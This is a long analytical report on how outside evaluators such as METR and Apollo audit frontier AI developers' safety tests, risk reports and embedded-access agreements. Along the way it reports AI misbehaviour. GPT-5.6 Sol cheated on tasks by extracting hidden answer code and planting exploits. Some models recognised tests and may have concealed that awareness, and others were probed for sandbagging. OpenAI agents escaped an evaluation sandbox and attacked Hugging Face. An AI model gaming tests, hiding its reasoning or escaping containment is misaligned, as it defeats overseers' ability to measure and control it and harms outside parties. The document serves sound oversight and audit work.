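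Repeating tests matters because scores often disagree. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare several organisations' results on the same measure, they found gaps of more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Such gaps can come from different settings or from chance, and readers can't tell which without knowing the settings. The survey may make developers look somewhat worse than they are, because it could miss settings reported in documents outside its sources.

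### Publishing the lowest of five runs

Return to the developer with 50 laboratory questions. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of answering any one of them correctly each time the staff ask it. It will average 10 correct answers out of 50, but luck will move the score from run to run. The standard deviation, the usual measure of that spread, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

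or about 5.7 percentage points, so a score of 14% or 26% would be unremarkable.

If the staff run the whole test five times and publish only the lowest score, that score will average slightly under seven correct answers, or between 13% and 14%, even though they haven't altered any answers or grades. If the test plan treated any score below 15% as reassuring, one run would fall below that line about 19% of the time, but the lowest of five would do so about 65% of the time.

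The calculation assumes that luck affects every question on every run. If the model always answers the same ten questions correctly and always fails the other forty, five runs give five identical scores and the staff have nothing to choose from. Real tests probably fall between these two cases. Staff could still get different scores to choose from by changing the prompt or the checkpoint between runs.

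STREAM would not necessarily expose this. It asks for the number of runs behind the published statistics, and the developer could truthfully answer "one". It also asks for a measure of uncertainty, which would help a little, because the 95% confidence interval around a score of 14% is roughly 4% to 24%, which includes the true figure of 20%. But the interval allows only for chance within the published run, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the true figure was near the top. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of analysing benchmark results may fail to quantify uncertainty accurately even without selective reporting.

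A full list of runs would expose the choice, provided the auditor could check it against computing records to confirm that it was complete. The test plan would also help if it fixed in advance how many runs would count and how the staff would combine them. Averaging all five would have cut the standard deviation to about 2.5 points. Even honest staff who dislike four results can easily persuade themselves that those runs were only debugging, but this is much harder if they labeled each run before seeing its score.

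### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes the dispute is over what the test runs mean. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models work on their own, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, shortly before OpenAI launched it as its flagship model. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards, both through the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a model. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for Codex, its coding software, and updated its answers to METR's risk questionnaire.

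METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR says both sides understood informally that this review was meant to check for confidential information, and that it didn't change its conclusions or tone because of the review. It also says that OpenAI could legally block any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that the public therefore should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

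The test was meant to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR gives a model software tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect the rate.

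METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the test's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The interval is so wide because METR excluded the cheating attempts, which left it with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

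This can happen even when nobody has falsified or lost any records. The transcripts show that the model took a forbidden shortcut, but they can't show whether it would have finished the task without it. Counting the attempt as a failure in effect assumes that it would not have, which may understate a dangerous ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Testers would have to close the loophole and rerun the task to find out.

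After publishing its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 more unintended solutions in one version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those problems. The model still solved eight, so its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score almost four times as much. In another version of the test, Anthropic found three such solutions and marked them wrong without a rerun. Its change log describes both methods, so readers can judge the corrections for themselves.

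METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing systems, and that the model could not fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The judgement seems reasonable, but part of the evidence came from the company under review. METR said only that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. Its statement doesn't confirm OpenAI's stronger claim that the model did not reach the lower "High" threshold.

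METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect and report cheating and concealment, it would probably notice something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR credited OpenAI for monitoring internal use, being willing to share incidents, and not training the model against its chain of thought, which might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR also said that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. This argument is plausible, and it makes a clean record hard to interpret. METR says testers cannot resolve this with a traditional evaluation before release and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

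### When a model recognises the test

A test of how a model tends to behave is useful only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Researchers look for signs of recognition in the network's internal activity and in the text the model produces. They call the signs in the text verbalised evaluation awareness.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing of Claude Opus 4.6, but did find high levels of verbalised awareness of being tested, according to a statement quoted in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation*. Apollo therefore doubted that it could gain much evidence either way without substantial further experiments. A summary that reported only that Apollo found no egregious misalignment would have been accurate, but far more reassuring than Apollo thought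 the test justified.

Anthropic's later system cards contain similar warnings. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model wrote about 30% more comments about testing than Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributed this mostly to more frequent refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, its researchers found signs in the model's internal activity that it was representing the situation as a possible test. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalised awareness of testing significantly more than earlier models did. It described Claude Mythos 5's awareness of testing and reasoning about grading as "significant, and not always verbalized".

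Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol verbalised awareness of being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did. It adds that OpenAI's system card warned against assuming this was good news. Forkast, a trade news site, says the model has learned to keep its awareness internal. That is possible, but written comments would also fall if the model recognised fewer tests.

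Recognising a test also doesn't guarantee that a model can game it. In one of Apollo's assessments of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the testers wanted. Forkast reports that in about 70% of those samples the model was entirely wrong about what they were measuring, so its strategies didn't work.

An auditor with full transcripts can count a model's written comments about being tested, and the International Network asks evaluators to report these comments alongside the results. But it cautions that a lack of comments does not rule out awareness, and that researchers are still working out how to measure awareness the model doesn't put in writing. Looking for that awareness inside the model requires more access than METR listed for GPT-5.6 Sol.

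### Weak elicitation and unsuitable tests

A low score may also reflect the testers' methods. McCaslin and colleagues cite research from 2023 which found that better prompting, tools and supporting software could each make a model's scores comparable to those of a significantly larger one. Safeguards can lower scores too, because a model may refuse a question that it could answer, or appear to lack dangerous knowledge that a determined user could recover. Testers often use a version with fewer safeguards for this reason, but removing them can also reduce performance. On two tests of OpenAI's o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without.

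The format of a test can also hide an improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology troubleshooting test, which suggested no progress. OpenAI used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it, but the original scores would still have misled readers.

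Good records can make these problems easier to spot. A specialist can criticise the recorded prompts, time limits and tools, and can see from the discarded settings whether the staff looked for better ones. Faults in how a provider runs the model are harder to see, because a compressed or misconfigured copy may only score a little lower. The International Network suggests first comparing a small sample with published scores and investigating any large difference. But a specialist who finds a weakness knows only that the model's true ability may be higher, and would need to run another test to find out by how much.

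### The tested version and the released version

Like DeepSeek, OpenAI has used one name for more than one version of a model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), it gave ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August, less than a month after publishing the original system card. People using GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex or ChatGPT Work stayed on the earlier version. The document labels the versions "July" and "August", which helps readers, though a month is less exact than a checkpoint identifier.

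METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, so it could not cover the changes OpenAI made later for the August version. Someone who reads about METR's test and then opens ChatGPT may be using a version METR never tested. The new version may be no more dangerous, but the June transcripts cannot show that. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds.

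## What have outside reviewers been able to check so far?

Outside reviewers have tested frontier models and criticised developers' arguments about risk, sometimes after seeing substantial confidential material. No published review appears to have checked whether a developer ran its scheduled tests on time. Much of the public evidence about how these reviews work comes from METR, which usually describes what a company showed it and what the company could remove.

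### Testing, reviewing and checking compliance

Outside reviewers can run their own tests on a model, review the reasoning in a developer's report, or check whether the developer followed its own safety framework. Each of these covers a different part of the five checks.

| Check | Running her own tests | Reviewing the developer's reasoning | Checking compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer's test take place? | No | She usually has to assume so | Yes, if she sees logs and computing records |
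| When? | No | Rarely | Yes, if she also has the due dates and approval records |
| On which version? | Only for her own test, and only if the developer identifies the checkpoint | As the developer states it | Yes, if she can match identifiers |
| With what method and result? | Fully for her own test | In part, from what the developer shares | In part |
| Does the conclusion follow? | Her result may support or undermine it | Yes, this is the main purpose | Only where the framework sets a standard for it |

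Most of METR's published work falls in the first two columns. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on its own model evaluations, from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, including its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The other three concern models from DeepSeek or Qwen, which outsiders could download and run. METR takes no payment for its evaluations or reviews, but accepts access to the companies' models and free use of them.

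METR has also tested safeguards. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* describes how one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI. Attacking a company's monitoring is a much better check on whether it works than reading the company's description of it, but it doesn't show whether the company tested its models on schedule.

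### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion with very different grounds for confidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference explicit. The levels measure how far readers can rely on an audit's findings, so even a level 4 audit could conclude that a developer's practices were terrible.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At level 2, she sees more non-public material, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at risks across the whole organisation. At levels 3 and 4, she assumes less and verifies more claims directly, across all the relevant systems and procedures. By level 4, she should be able to rule out material deception by the company.

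Suppose a developer gives an auditor four dated test logs to support its claim of quarterly testing. At level 1, she can check whether the logs agree with the company's account, but she largely has to assume that they are genuine and complete. At level 2, she might also compare them with approval emails and computing records, and interview the people who ran the tests. That would expose most honest mistakes and many careless lies, but staff determined to deceive her could still forge several matching sets of records. At level 4, an auditor would have to rule out even this kind of forgery.

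According to Brundage and colleagues, the best outside assessments at the time of writing reached level 1. Most used only public information and public products. Developers that gave outsiders more access negotiated a separate contract each time, usually kept the terms private, and could influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

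Brundage and colleagues judge levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. As the forged logs suggest, an auditor would need evidence that the company could not have altered. It would also need enough skilled people to examine an entire developer. Brundage and colleagues want philanthropists, governments and AI companies to pay for research on methods for auditing at these levels, and the leading companies to take part in early trials.

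### A survey of sixteen employees

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. The first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 or 4.1 would take harmful actions on its own. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. For a similar review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

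METR's next review is more informative because METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate scientific research and development, so the risk of catastrophe from such automation was very low. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its supporting software and tools.

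Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. Five had initially answered something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which means Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

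The miscount was fairly minor, but it is a clear case of an outsider finding an error in a published result. METR found it by comparing Anthropic's public statement with what the company said in correspondence. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check what the five employees had said. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had pressed them hard to change their answers, though it noted that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey.

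The survey's answer scale was a larger problem. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a researcher, they would have ticked the same box as people who thought it impossible. Anthropic could then have truthfully reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold, even though a 40% chance is not a very low risk.

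METR also thought the survey's wording might have nudged staff towards reassuring answers. Staff read in the survey that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers.

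METR also had an objection that better survey data would not have answered. Anthropic had focused on whether AI could automate research completely, but METR argued that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the overall direction. So although METR agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, it was uncertain whether this was enough to show that the risk was low.

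METR agreed that the overall risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It relied substantially on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had largely automated any dangerous field of science. Some of the evidence that persuaded METR became available only after Anthropic had released the model, so it could not have informed the release decision.

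The review also took about two months. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR published two versions of the review, one based on the report it had received and another that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the first version, which shows the miscount.

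METR found Anthropic's summaries of the survey and of its internal monitoring generally consistent with what the company had told it in correspondence. That is useful, but it mostly checks one company statement against another. METR did not examine the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, or whether Anthropic was right to keep some supporting evidence private. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and it redacted nothing.

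### What more access revealed about the August report

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, with far more access for the second. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the company's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact, but it made no redactions, and METR changed no conclusions in response to its comments. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discussed what was apparently this review under the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

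A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak arguments but is unlikely to spot a false premise. For example, if Anthropic's staff had misstated the date of a test, Jurkovic and colleagues could have noticed only if another passage contradicted it or they already knew the correct date.

For the second review, published on 5 November, METR had the private Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic supplied internal data for the wider investigation over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that METR also drew on interviews with employees. METR was trying to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI development.

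METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

That finding matters because it concerns a gap between what a developer published and what its own data showed. Outsiders with only the public report could have suspected such a gap but not measured it. METR's October and November reviews of the same report relied on very different evidence, but they covered different sections, so comparing them doesn't show what METR would have missed in November with less access.

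METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on her colleagues' work, concluded from the evidence and Anthropic's policy that models had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration", but METR's official wording was more cautious. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends partly on how the developer defines it, and Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026).

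This time Anthropic did redact material. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. It said that Anthropic had removed some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Readers can't check those findings, so they have to trust METR on those points, which is probably better than having to trust Anthropic.

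Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and that competitors could learn from them how to develop AI faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. His argument is reasonable for explanations of what caused the speed-up, but weaker for an overall rate of improvement, from which a competitor would learn much less.

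### Four companies and the option to leave

METR has also tried reviewing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone released a new model, which makes it better suited to a schedule than a review tied to a launch.

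Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also provided non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

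The companies could not veto that report. They received a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made small changes in response to comments, either for accuracy or to add information. METR reasonably saw this as an improvement on earlier arrangements that required it to submit some reports for approval. But the companies had other ways to influence what the public saw.

Any company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. Four companies appear in the report, but readers can't tell whether a fifth started and left. If a fifth company had had the worst results and withdrawn, METR could still have published an accurate account of the other four, and readers wouldn't have known that the sample was unusually good. There is no evidence that this happened, but the rules would have concealed it if it had.

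Companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR explicitly mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any specific note.

METR was unusually frank about how its need for good working relationships with companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies.

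A commenter on METR's post concluded that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation", which seems right about the balance of power. The same commenter said that METR had withheld unflattering claims to preserve its relationships, but didn't mention that METR withheld only claims it thought weak and of little relevance. A cautious reviewer might do that even without a relationship to protect. But the relationship may have affected METR's judgment of which claims were defensible or relevant, and nobody outside can check whether it did. METR stood by its conclusions, but said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

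### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

Investigating an incident tests whether outsiders can reconstruct what happened from records. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes how METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour during the attack, which lasted several days.

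In August, METR published a report that it called a "brief independent investigation". METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they were not supposed to have, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Investigators can establish numbers like these fairly directly if the logs are complete. METR also concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked. This is harder to verify because it requires interpreting what the agents wrote.

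The attack was easier to verify in one respect, because it affected another company, and a victim can hold evidence that the developer does not control. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. A routine safety test usually leaves no evidence outside the developer's control unless an outside tester takes part.

Investigations of this kind also produce more text than people can read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed this set in August while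 assembling material to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

METR's involvement therefore helped reveal a gap before METR had reviewed the missing transcripts. Preparing records for an outsider can make staff ask whether the records are complete. The gap also shows the risk of relying on an AI search to decide which records are relevant, because a reviewer who receives only the results may never learn what the search missed.

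Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The process found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity, which is good evidence that the scan could detect incidents like those four. But Anthropic designed the scan, its own model reviewed the flagged transcripts, and the other 472 million or so received only the initial scan.

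An outside reviewer could take a random sample of those remaining transcripts, though sampling is a poor way to find something very rare. If she read $n$ of them and found no incident, she could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

If an outside reviewer read 3,000 transcripts and found no incidents, that would put the incident rate below one in 1,000. Among 472 million transcripts, there could still be as many as 472,000 incidents. She would do better to check how the first scan worked and plant artificial incidents to see whether it caught them.

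### Compliance reviews and internal audit

A compliance review starts from the developer's promises. The reviewer works out what evidence would show that the developer kept each one, then asks for that evidence. Brundage and colleagues include such reviews in their proposal for audits, which would compare a company's practices with its own policies, regulations, and good practice elsewhere in the industry.

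This kind of review suits the first three of the five checks. An experienced auditor can compare a due date with a time stamp without expertise in biological weapons or access to the test questions, so the review should cost less and create fewer security risks than a review of the science. The main difficulty is vague promises, such as Anthropic's 30-day clause. A good reviewer would report that such a promise could not be checked, which would at least put pressure on the developer to rewrite it.

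Compliance reviews could also encourage developers to promise less. Reviewers could reduce this incentive by reporting each year which promises a developer removed or weakened, as well as whether it kept the rest.

Anthropic does not have to publish the findings of its yearly outside compliance review. A summary listing each promise, whether the company kept it, and whether the reviewer was able to check it would reveal very little sensitive information. If Anthropic publishes only a statement that a review took place, outsiders will know little more than they did before.

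According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so. Anthropic itself invited METR. METR's criticisms suggest that an invited reviewer can still be fairly blunt, but having a trust or board choose the reviewer would remove one reason to doubt the review.

An internal audit team consists of employees who check other employees' work and report to the board, not to the managers they are checking. It could keep a calendar of every test due, record when each one finished, and investigate any gap while people still remembered what happened. It could see far more than most outsiders, and the company would have less reason to worry about leaks. But its members depend on the company for their salaries, and the public usually doesn't see their findings.

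Internal review is also easy to confuse with independent review. Anthropic gave METR an internal review of its February report, which helped METR but could not replace an outside examination. In a section of the August report called "Claude's review of this risk assessment", Anthropic's own model comments on the company's case. That may well catch mistakes, but it is not independent.

The two approaches work better together. An internal team could check every scheduled test, and an outside reviewer could repeat a random sample of those checks from the original records. If the results agreed, the reviewer would have a reason to rely on the rest of the team's work. Brundage and colleagues also propose a non-profit body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed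 companies.

### Has anyone checked the dates?

METR's list of publications up to 5 November 2026 includes model evaluations, attacks on monitoring systems and reviews of risk reports, but no check on whether a developer completed its scheduled tests on time. No other organisation appears to have published one either. The best evidence on punctuality is still Anthropic's own admission in 2024 that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late.

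Reviewers have so far concentrated on whether models are dangerous, understandably, because testing a dangerous model on schedule doesn't make it safe. Access may be less of an obstacle than it was. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that since October 2026, six METR employees have had access to Anthropic's systems broadly comparable to that of the company's own risk assessors. Someone with that access could probably check a year of test dates fairly quickly, if the company had kept the records.

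The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview shows how narrow such a check could be. It was unclear whether Anthropic had determined before 8 March 2026 that the model posed significantly greater risks than its public models. METR was already reviewing Anthropic's February Risk Report by then, but its review covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A reviewer with a wider scope could have asked Anthropic when it made that determination and requested the email or meeting record that proved it.

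## On what terms do outside evaluators work inside AI companies?

Which records an outside evaluator may request depends on the developer's terms of access. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the evaluators much more freedom than OpenAI's agreements appear to, especially over whom they may talk to.

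Anthropic and OpenAI both made public promises about outside evaluators in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 September that his company would follow Anthropic. He also promised evaluators "employee-like access", and days later OpenAI added that they should have "editorial independence".

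Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of them said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

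### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. The six METR employees have company hardware and office space as well as access to internal systems, CNA reported. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk (the risk that a model will not act as its developers intend), according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

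Evaluators may not access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' internal design (their architecture). Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when an assessment needs them. The exclusion of legal advice could matter more for checking a schedule. If Anthropic's lawyers had discussed whether the Mythos analysis was overdue, METR probably could not read what they wrote.

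Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may describe the redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Suppose METR found that Anthropic had finished a test in May that it had promised for March, and METR cited a chart of computing use as evidence. If the chart fell into one of the agreed categories, Anthropic could have it removed. METR could still publish the finding, tell readers that some of the evidence was missing, and object to the removal. Readers would then know that they had to take METR's word for the date.

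The protection depends heavily on the categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists the same three kinds of information that are already off limits to METR, which would leave little to redact. But Anthropic also considers details of computing and training commercially sensitive. If the same categories governed Anthropic's redactions to METR's November review, they can cover important evidence despite being narrow.

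Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. Anthropic chose METR and agreed to the terms voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner.

### How evaluators gain access at Anthropic

Outside evaluators at Anthropic fall into three tiers. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may publicly challenge. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and employee-like access.

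SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit that designed the virology troubleshooting test, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report, and Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

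Companies have sensible reasons to limit a new evaluator's access at first. The evaluator may not know which technical details would help an attacker or a competitor. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves approval rights over new firms' reports while they learn how its models work. But an evaluator that hopes for promotion to a higher tier has a reason to avoid annoying the company. If Anthropic refused to approve a report from the lowest tier, the public might never learn that the report existed.

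Anthropic could reduce both problems by publishing the criteria for promotion and a list of every review it commissions, including any it declines to approve. Neither disclosure would reveal anything useful about biological weapons.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. It said it would give them access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff, "based on what each evaluation needs". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the announcement at length and shows how much the four assignments differ.

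Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its searches and experiments. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another assessment of the monitoring systems.

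Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs after the main stage of training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work, which seems fair. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping a company fix its models is different from telling the public whether the company's claims are true.

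None of these assignments includes checking whether OpenAI ran its scheduled evaluations on time, though an assessor might see the dates while examining test results.

### Apollo's four months

Apollo has described its terms in the most detail. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

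The six Apollo researchers OpenAI plans to embed will be able to see relevant code and data, query intermediate checkpoints, and examine the results of reinforcement learning, including the available reasoning traces and the rewards the model received. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, this access covers only the agreed claims and specific models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

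OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If someone not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. An employee who wanted to tell Apollo privately about a skipped test would therefore have to be on the list already or accept that OpenAI would know about the conversation.

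Apollo also cannot publish information from its interviews with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

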